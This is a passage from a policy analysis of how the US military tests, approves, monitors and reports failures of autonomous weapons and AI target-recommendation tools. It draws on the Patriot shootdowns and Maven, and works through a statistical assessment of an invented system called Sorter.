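The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed that it was diving at them and had about a minute to decide. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in May 2004, identified several causes:

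- The criteria for recognising such a missile were very broad and had not been adjusted to the weapons Iraq actually had.
- The crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed without its crew knowing.

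A second warning came within about two days. A Patriot battery's radar was tracking an American F-16, and the pilot, who thought the radar was an enemy's, fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost, so that the system could not fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, a Patriot unit saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired at once. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

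The standby order put a human step in front of a system that still produced false tracks. It also created a new risk, because the officer thought of "ready" as a preparation, while in the software it gave permission to fire. The second false track differed in kind from the first, so even a perfect correction to the anti-radiation criteria might not have saved White. The Therac-25's last overdose likewise came from a different software fault than the one before it.

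A civil regulator would probably have shut down every Patriot battery after the Tornado was lost, but in Kuwait that would have left troops exposed to the real ballistic missiles Iraq was firing. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later counted nine Patriot engagements against these missiles and judged all of them successful or probably successful. Short of a shutdown, commanders could have taken the batteries out of automatic mode altogether, so that readying a launcher would not fire it. They could also have required confirmation from a second source before anyone shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile, a threat that Iraq barely posed. The Patriot needed something like an airworthiness directive, which can restrict one function on every aircraft while leaving the others in use.

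In a short summary of its findings released in January 2005, the board criticised the system's poor identification of friendly aircraft, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, and its largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software. Crews had already seen the identification problem in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper repair. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, wrote that operational tests had also shown that the system misclassified aircraft.

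Feedback therefore began to fail years before the war. People had observed the fault, but their observations had apparently not led anyone with enough authority to correct it or restrict the system. When a ministry says it collects data on a weapon in service, an assessor should ask for an example of something the ministry changed or switched off as a result.

The board also pointed out that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. That gave the system millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so two shootdowns is a tiny rate. But by Hawley's count, American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets during the main fighting, and two of those were friendly aircraft. Both figures are fair, but the second is the better guide to how far a crew should trust the system when it recommends a shot.

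### What Directive 3000.09 requires after fielding

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires the director of operational test to set standards for collecting data after fielding and to decide what each programme must collect once its first operational test is over. Before a weapon is fielded, the senior reviewers must confirm that there is monitoring in place, and this monitoring must cover the weapon's data inputs as well as how and where troops use it.

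But the directive contains no counterpart to the 24-hour rule. It defines an "unintended engagement" but doesn't require anyone to report one to the officials who approved the weapon. It also doesn't require the service to suspend use of the weapon while it investigates, and it doesn't name an official who can withdraw the approval. A commander or the secretary can order troops to stop using a weapon, but a commander may know only about the incidents in one region, as the Yakima hospital knew only about its own patient.

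Other military rules fill part of the gap. American forces have to investigate friendly fire and report possible war crimes. The Patriot cases would fall under the first duty. An attack that kills civilians because a classifier misidentified a bus as a launcher might fall under neither, since an honest mistake isn't necessarily a crime.

The GGE on LAWS draft has a similar limit. States would have to maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents with autonomous weapons "that may involve violations of IHL" (international humanitarian law). Each state would investigate itself, and the draft doesn't require it to tell other users of the same weapon. States would not have to report a fault that makes a weapon hit friendly troops, or one that an operator catches in time, even though engineers could learn from such faults before they cause a violation.

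### Reports of civilian harm

In December 2023 the Pentagon created a broader process for attacks that harm civilians, through an instruction on civilian harm mitigation and response. Commands must accept reports from outside groups as well as their own troops, and assess whether an American operation more likely than not harmed civilians, even if no one suspects a crime. This is the closest military equivalent to the FDA's rule that a hospital must report a death if a medical device may have contributed to it.

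The process needs staff, and in March 2025 news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the policy office responsible for this work, along with the civilian protection centre mentioned earlier. The instruction still seems to have been in place in June 2026, because the Senate committee's defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would require a report on progress in implementing it.

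Cutting the number of investigators also makes figures on civilian harm harder to interpret. If half as many people look into reports, the number of confirmed cases will probably fall even if the weapons are no safer. Anyone who cites a fall in confirmed civilian deaths should also give the number of reports received and the number investigated.

### The incident repository in the defence bill

The most direct attempt to create a reporting system is in the Senate committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association reports that it would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee's summary, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, describes the repository as "centralized". A single repository would let someone notice that three units in different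 regions had reported the same fault. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS.

Much of the committee's language comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill has no repository, but unlike the directive, it would make each verification of a weapon expire after three years. A fielded weapon would then need a new review, as if troops had never used it. This would give reviewers a regular chance to refuse a weapon that had performed badly in service, without anyone having to demand its withdrawal. However, a "substantially similar" variant would also count as verified, which could let a series of small changes escape scrutiny.

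The Coons-Reed bill would also exempt operator-supervised weapons that stop sudden or massed attacks by shooting at materiel targets, such as incoming missiles. Patriot batteries defending a base against missiles would probably qualify. The bill requires data collection after the first operational test only for systems covered by its general policy, so the requirement would not apply to these exempt weapons. The 2023 directive is stricter in this respect, because it exempts such weapons from senior review but still requires testing and data collection. If the final law includes the bill's exemption, Congress should at least make sure the repository covers these weapons.

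The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon, but an amendment to it is broader in one way. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the amendment calls for a policy on AI that supports or materially influences decisions about the use of force, including target development and recommendations to attack. A reporting duty that used this definition could cover decision-support systems, whose mistakes may otherwise be recorded as human errors.

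None of these provisions had become law by mid-October. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of taking up its bill, but the motion needed 60 votes. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists a further motion on 27 July. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats opposed both bills mainly because of the war with Iran, and that House Republicans planned to attach a disputed voting law to theirs. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills on 15 October, when the Senate text was still the committee's version. Negotiators could easily drop the repository from the final bill for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons.

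### Strikes that nobody knows were wrong

Even when the law requires people to report failures, they can report only the ones they know about. An aircraft crash is hard to miss, and a hospital patient usually has relatives and a medical record. But a crew that attacks a lorry may see only an explosion and smoke. If they thought the lorry carried weapons, the attack looks like a success even if they were wrong.

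On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew and their commanders had watched the driver of a car, an aid worker, for hours and thought he was carrying explosives. The military first described the attack as a blow against Islamic State, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called it righteous. The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, after reporters had visited the site, spoken to the aid worker's colleagues and examined security-camera footage. Many journalists were in Kabul that month. If the strike had hit a village that outsiders could not reach, the military might still count it as a success.

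Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tried to measure this gap for *The New York Times* in 2017. They visited the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians. The American-led coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in about one in 157 of its strikes in Iraq, a rate 31 times lower. The national rate may have been quite different from the rate in the north, but regional differences seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

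Under-reporting can even make the more accurate of two weapons look worse, so that an official who relied on the records would withdraw it. Suppose that each is used in 400 attacks. The first hits the wrong target 40 times, but its users recognise only four of those mistakes, so its recorded error rate is 1%. The second hits the wrong target ten times, but its users film the aftermath of every attack and recognise nine of the mistakes, so its recorded rate is just over 2%.

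The public also rarely learns how many times an armed force has used a weapon, so it cannot turn a count of failures into a rate, as the FAA can with the flight hours that airlines log. For an autonomous weapon, the number of launches would not be enough, because a weapon that searches for nine hours has many more chances to make a mistake than one that searches for ten minutes. A useful record would include how long the weapon searched and how many objects it examined and rejected.

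A partial answer is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of attacks, whether or not anybody has complained. Suppose investigators examine 60 of the 400 attacks and find that six hit the wrong target. The estimated error rate is then 10% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 20%). This estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on which mistakes happened to come to light. The investigators would need the weapon's sensor recordings, later satellite pictures and, where possible, witnesses. They should record "could not tell" as a separate result, because counting those cases as correct would again treat undetected mistakes as correct attacks.

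Some attacks will remain impossible to check, particularly deep in enemy territory, which weakens any approval that relies on later correction. A regulator can let a doubtful product onto the market on condition that its maker monitors it closely, but this makes sense only if somebody can see the results. If an armed force can't find out what a weapon hit, it needs stronger evidence before fielding the weapon and tighter limits on its use afterwards.

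### Reporting without helping the enemy

Armed forces have good reasons to keep incident reports secret. Like detailed test results, the reports could help an enemy deceive the weapon. They may also reveal where troops were, which sensors they had and how long they took to react. Soldiers may be less honest about a near miss if they expect newspapers to report it or expect to lose a promotion over it.

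These are reasons to limit who reads the details, but they don't justify failing to report incidents or keeping the reports inside the unit that made the mistake. Every other unit with the same weapon needs a warning, and so do allies who fly near it, as the Tornado's crew did. The testers and the officials who approved the weapon already have the clearances to read a classified account.

The civil practice of keeping the study of incidents separate from punishment can also work in secret. American military aviation already runs safety investigations apart from disciplinary ones and promises some witnesses confidentiality. A classified version of NASA's reporting system could take reports from weapon crews and analysts, remove their names, and send the lessons to everyone who uses the weapon. An office outside the crews' and analysts' chain of command should run it. The protection would have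 to exclude deliberate crimes, as it does in aviation.

Congress has already written a workable rule for a related problem, waivers of Directive 3000.09. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the notice itself must be unclassified and must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. More sensitive details can go in a classified annex. An incident notice could follow the same pattern, with the weapon, the kind of harm and any restriction in the unclassified part, and the exact cause in the annex.

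The Patriot reports show that some openness is possible even about a weapon still in use. The British ministry published its inquiry's main findings and withheld some details, and the Defense Science Board condensed a classified study into a few public pages. But both came out more than a year after the shootdowns, too late to help anyone flying in that war. The confidential warning has to go out within hours, and the public account can follow later. A yearly table would add little risk if it gave only how many attacks there were, how many were investigated, how many hit the wrong target, and how many times an official restricted or withdrew a weapon.

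## A worked assessment of an AI target-recommendation system

This section applies the seven questions from the first section together to an invented program called Sorter. An American brigade uses Sorter against an army that hides rocket launchers among civilian traffic. Each day it screens 1,000 vehicles in drone and satellite images and proposes some of them as targets. The commander sees a cropped picture, a map position and a confidence score, usually decides within 30 seconds, and sends the approved targets to an artillery unit. In this example, the Pentagon says that people exercised judgment over Sorter when they designed, tested and fielded it, and that a commander still approves every target.

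### Which rules cover it

Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover Sorter, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems and Sorter doesn't fire anything. A lawyer might argue that Sorter and the artillery's guided shells together make up one weapon system. The directive's testing rules would then apply, but Sorter would still not need senior review. The combined system would be exempt from that review as a semi-autonomous system because the commander selects each target with a click, however little thought goes into it.

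Other rules cover parts of the process. The law of war binds the commander, and the Joint Staff has standards for choosing targets. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page edition of those standards, which explains how staff should identify and approve targets. But an approval procedure doesn't limit how often the software that suggests targets may be wrong. The Pentagon's ethical principles call for testing within well-defined uses, and September's software instruction requires teams to verify that an AI capability's benchmarks are sufficient. Neither appears to give a numerical limit, or to name someone outside the programme who could reject Sorter.

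Congress has ordered something closer to an assessment in section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, the law sets no performance thresholds, and a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A brigade's targeting staff could be much smaller than that, so Sorter could propose thousands of targets without falling under the required assessments.

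The rules for human targeting staff are changing too. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. A person starts each action under the existing procedures, but under the new doctrine AI would reportedly start some steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The same would be true of Sorter, so the official's statement doesn't establish how much the person who approves a target has to know.

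No public American rule currently appears to require anyone senior to approve Sorter before a brigade uses it. The House defence bill would set rules for AI that recommends targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Britain's JSP 936 already covers such software, but it leaves the approval decision to the organisation that wants the software.

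### What is known about Maven

The nearest real system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines data from drones, satellites and other sources on one map and helps staff find and process targets. In March 2026, a memo from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out to make it a "program of record", which brings stable funding (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), so section 1533 plainly covers it. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

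The Pentagon is also using Maven for more tasks. Its AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). No single error rate could describe a platform with so many uses, so a regulator would have to examine its target-finding function separately.

In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Maven has very likely improved since then, but no newer figures seem to be public. The early figures also don't include how often Maven mistook something else for a tank, an error that matters more to civilians in passing vehicles.

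More is known about Maven's speed. According to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*, 2026). American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people were working at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

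A person's approval may not always be much of a check. Witnesses told Congress in September that it may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the pace of the machines could end up driving people's decisions. According to Just Security, reporting on Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, indicated that operators often treated its recommendations as though a person had made the decision. The time pressure may grow, since one tool is designed to give US commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

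*Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that decision-support software could make military planning faster and more flexible, with fewer people, while maintaining quality and human judgment. That seems achievable for resupplying ammunition, one of the processes it examines. For targeting, Clark points out that the planners a program replaces had different kinds of expertise and checked each other's work. Using the program may therefore remove those checks.

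A person's approval can fail even when the software is not to blame. No public finding has shown AI to be at fault in the strike on the Iranian girls' school mentioned earlier. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes people validating the strike with satellite images and intelligence reviews, and Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date. Testers who scored Sorter against the same outdated database would make a similar mistake, because they would count the school as a correct proposal.

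The public may not learn for years that software had a part in an attack. In 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but a person still had to judge whether it was a target. The ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle held three farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The American military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only this year, in Manson's book.

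The number of strikes Maven has aided remains classified. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived in December 2017. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and outsiders who don't know which strikes used Maven can't separate the two causes. When Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment interviewed Manson, he complained that the government won't disclose even basic facts about which AI systems it uses in war. Ansari (2026), a congresswoman from Arizona, proposed an amendment that would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on how it used AI in the strikes on Iran.

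### A thousand vehicles a day

Suppose that Sorter, which is an invented system, has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, the two measures used in the IDx-DR trial. On a typical day, 20 of the 1,000 vehicles are lawful targets and 980 are not. Sorter proposes 19 of the 20 lawful targets (0.95 × 20) and about 20 of the 980 other vehicles (0.02 × 980), so about half of its proposals are wrong.

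| | Lawful targets among 1,000 vehicles | Correct proposals | Wrong proposals | Share of proposals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As approved (specificity 98%) | 20 | 19 | About 20 | 51% |
| After an update (specificity 97%) | 20 | 19 | About 29 | 61% |
| As approved, with fewer launchers left | 5 | About 5 | About 20 | 81% |

An update that lowers specificity by one percentage point adds about ten wrong proposals a day, and six in ten proposals are then wrong. In the last row, the software is unchanged, but the brigade has destroyed most of the launchers, so a larger share of Sorter's proposals are ordinary traffic. Sorter's approval would need to state how common the targets have to be. Otherwise, Sorter could become unreliable while still approved as the brigade destroys more launchers.

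The commander is supposed to catch the wrong proposals. If the commander rejects 90% of them and accepts every correct one, the brigade makes about 21 attacks a day, two of them on the wrong vehicle. For only one attack in 100 to be wrong, the commander would have to reject 99% of the wrong proposals. Reviewing 39 proposals at 30 seconds each takes about 20 minutes, but the commander is looking at the same picture that Sorter misclassified, so a better decision might need a second source.

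The Pentagon could fairly reply that targeting staff make mistakes without Sorter too. Suppose that, working alone, they found five targets a day and got one wrong. With Sorter and a commander who rejects 90% of the wrong proposals, the share of attacks that hit the wrong vehicle falls from 20% to 9%. But the brigade attacks so much more that wrong attacks double from one a day to two. An official could truthfully call Sorter more accurate than the staff it replaced even though it contributed to more civilian deaths.

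### Noticing that an update has made it worse

A drop in specificity from 98% to 97% is hard to see. Testers need vehicles that they know are not targets, and have to count how many of them the new version proposes. The usual formula for a one-sample test gives the number of vehicles:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ 0.01]² ≈ 1,750

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at 5% significance, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm if specificity hasn't changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 97%. With 1,750 vehicles, the approved version would propose about 35 by mistake. The testers would raise the alarm at about 47 mistakes, and the worse version would make about 52 on average. If they care only whether Sorter has got worse, a one-sided test needs about 1,400 vehicles.

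They can do better by running the old and new versions on the same pictures. About 800 pictures are enough in the best case, where the new version repeats every old mistake and adds others. They need more if the update also corrects some old mistakes.

Sorting the mistakes by type of vehicle helps even more. Suppose buses make up 5% of the civilian traffic and the update made Sorter worse only at recognising buses. Its specificity for buses would have to fall from 98% to 78% to lower the overall figure by one point. A test set of 1,750 vehicles with the same mix would contain about 88 buses, and the number Sorter wrongly proposed would rise from about two to about 19, which is a large enough change to notice without a formula.

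Sorter processes pictures of 1,750 civilian vehicles in less than two days, but few of those pictures have reliable labels. Nobody attacks or investigates the vehicles that Sorter does not recommend as targets, and an analyst who labels them from the same pictures may repeat its mistakes. Getting reliable labels would require following a sample of vehicles long enough to learn what they were, or filming vehicles whose owners are known.

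It also matters who keeps the labelled pictures, and no public rule gives that task to the contractor, the brigade, the Pentagon's operational test office or the chief AI officer. The contractor could train the next version on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then show little. The brigade is also a poor choice, because it wants the update and is busy fighting a war. The operational test office would be a sensible holder, but its duties under Directive 3000.09 concern weapon systems, and it has lost much of its staff. The chief AI officer leads the team that section 1533 created, but also has the job of speeding up the adoption of AI.

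### The completed assessment

The right-hand column below describes what someone without a security clearance could learn if Sorter were real.

| Question | What a civil regulator would ask to see | What American military rules require on paper | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision did somebody make in advance? | An intended use that separates recognising a launcher from deciding to attack it | "Explicit, well-defined uses" | That the principle exists, but not what Sorter's stated use is |
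| Within which limits does it hold? | Terrain, weather, sensors, types of target, how common they are, and the commander's workload | Testing within the defined uses, with no list of limits | Nothing about Sorter |
| What failure rate did the approvers accept? | Separate limits for missed launchers and wrong proposals, fixed before the tests | "Sufficient" benchmarks, with no number | That no public threshold exists |
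| What evidence showed that the system met it? | A blind trial of Sorter and commanders together, on realistic traffic | Verification of the benchmarks, and a formal assessment by 2028 if Sorter has 500 users | Nothing, unless Congress or the Pentagon publishes results |
| Who approved it, and could they have said no? | A signed decision from an authority outside the programme | No senior review | Who holds the senior posts, but not who accepted Sorter |
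| What happens when the system changes? | A comparison with the approved version on pictures the contractor has never had | Testing and monitoring, but not the directive's new senior review for modified weapons | Nothing, unless somebody announces an update |
| What happens after an incident? | A duty to report, and an official who can suspend Sorter | Assessment of reported civilian harm, with no clear duty to record what the software proposed | Some of the harm, through journalists and aid groups, but rarely Sorter's part in it |

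Khlaaf and West want their risk thresholds to cover decision-support systems too, but nobody has published a threshold that could go in the third row. In April the Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability. Section 1533 makes the claim about use too strong, but the claim about reliability is fair, because the section orders a framework to be written and does not yet set a reliability standard.

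### Which gaps defeat the claim

The Pentagon claims that people made a judgment about Sorter. That claim fails if nobody can say what those people decided, what error rate they accepted or what evidence they had. A specificity of 98% sounds high, so an approver could have signed off on Sorter without working out that half its proposals would be wrong, and therefore without judging the risk to civilian drivers.

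If nobody set limits on the conditions in which the system can be used, the claim may hold for places that closely resemble the test range, but not for a city or a snowstorm. If nobody controls changes to the system, the claim holds for the version the testers examined but not for any later one. After a few months of updates, every version in use may be one that nobody approved.

An approver's conflict of interest weakens the claim that human judgment was exercised but doesn't defeat it, since a programme manager can still read a test report honestly. But if the only signature is on a purchase order, nobody approved Sorter for use. Poor incident reporting also weakens the claim, and defeats it if the approvers accepted thin evidence on the promise that they would monitor Sorter's performance in the war.

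An outsider often can't tell whether an answer is secret or doesn't exist. Until a legislator or auditor with security clearance confirms that the signed limits and test results exist, the claim is unproven but not necessarily false.

Anyone who relies on the commander's approval to fill these gaps needs to measure how often commanders reject known civilian vehicles that testers have mixed into the proposals during exercises. If commanders working at their normal speed reject 20 out of 100 such vehicles, the approval is mostly a formality. If they reject 90, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%.

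### A version that would pass

Sorter could pass if its intended use were limited to proposing two named models of rocket launcher, by day, in open desert, from two types of sensor. The commander would remain responsible for judging the military advantage and the danger to civilians. Sorter's engineers would also raise the confidence score a vehicle needs before Sorter proposes it. If this reduced sensitivity to 80% and raised specificity to 99.8%, Sorter would propose 16 launchers and about two other vehicles on a typical day.

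The drawback is that Sorter misses four launchers a day instead of one, and those launchers can kill soldiers. The approvers would have to accept this trade-off openly. In return, the commander has 18 proposals to consider instead of 39. At ten minutes each, they take three hours, which leaves time to send a drone for another look or to check the vehicle against a radar track.

By the 3/*n* rule, Sorter would show a specificity of at least 99.8% if it proposed none of 1,500 varied civilian vehicles as targets in a test. Its true specificity would need to be considerably higher than that for it to have a good chance of passing. At 99.99%, it would pass about 86% of the time.

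If commanders also reject 90% of the wrong proposals in a realistic trial, the brigade would attack a wrong vehicle about once every five days. At the bottom of the range for their rejection rate, it would do so once every three days. Testing can't settle whether that is tolerable, which is a moral and political question. For the life-cycle claim to hold, an official who could have refused must have seen the figure, compared it with the alternatives and accepted it in writing. Critics could still think the official was wrong, but they would have a specific decision to dispute.

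The simplest way for the United States to create such an approval would be to extend the senior review to software that proposes targets, and to remove the exemption that would otherwise apply when a commander clicks to approve a target. Senate bills contain some of the other parts of such an approval. According to Just Security, Elissa Slotkin's bill would require AI used in applying force to have error rates no higher than those of trained operators, Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, and Kirsten Gillibrand's would require uncertain outputs to go to a person for further review. None of the bills specifies how much time or information an operator needs.

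Sorter's approval would have to limit each commander's workload, for instance to six proposals an hour. American, British and NATO policies, as collected by The Cove, an Australian Army website, all use the word "appropriate" to describe the human role. A commander could call either 30 seconds or 30 minutes of review appropriate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to explain in their own doctrine how they will maintain the standard of civilian protection when they use AI. A published workload limit would be a concrete start, and an enemy would learn very little from it.

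An office outside the brigade and the contractor would hold the test pictures and compare every update with the approved version, one type of vehicle at a time. Sorter would store each proposal, the picture it was based on, the commander's decision and how long it took. Investigators would examine a random sample of attacks, and one named official could suspend Sorter everywhere on the day a serious fault was discovered.

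The missile-defence guns discussed earlier could pass this assessment more easily at sea, even though no one approves individual shots. Their targets are few and distinctive, and testers can fire at realistic drones and know what they hit.
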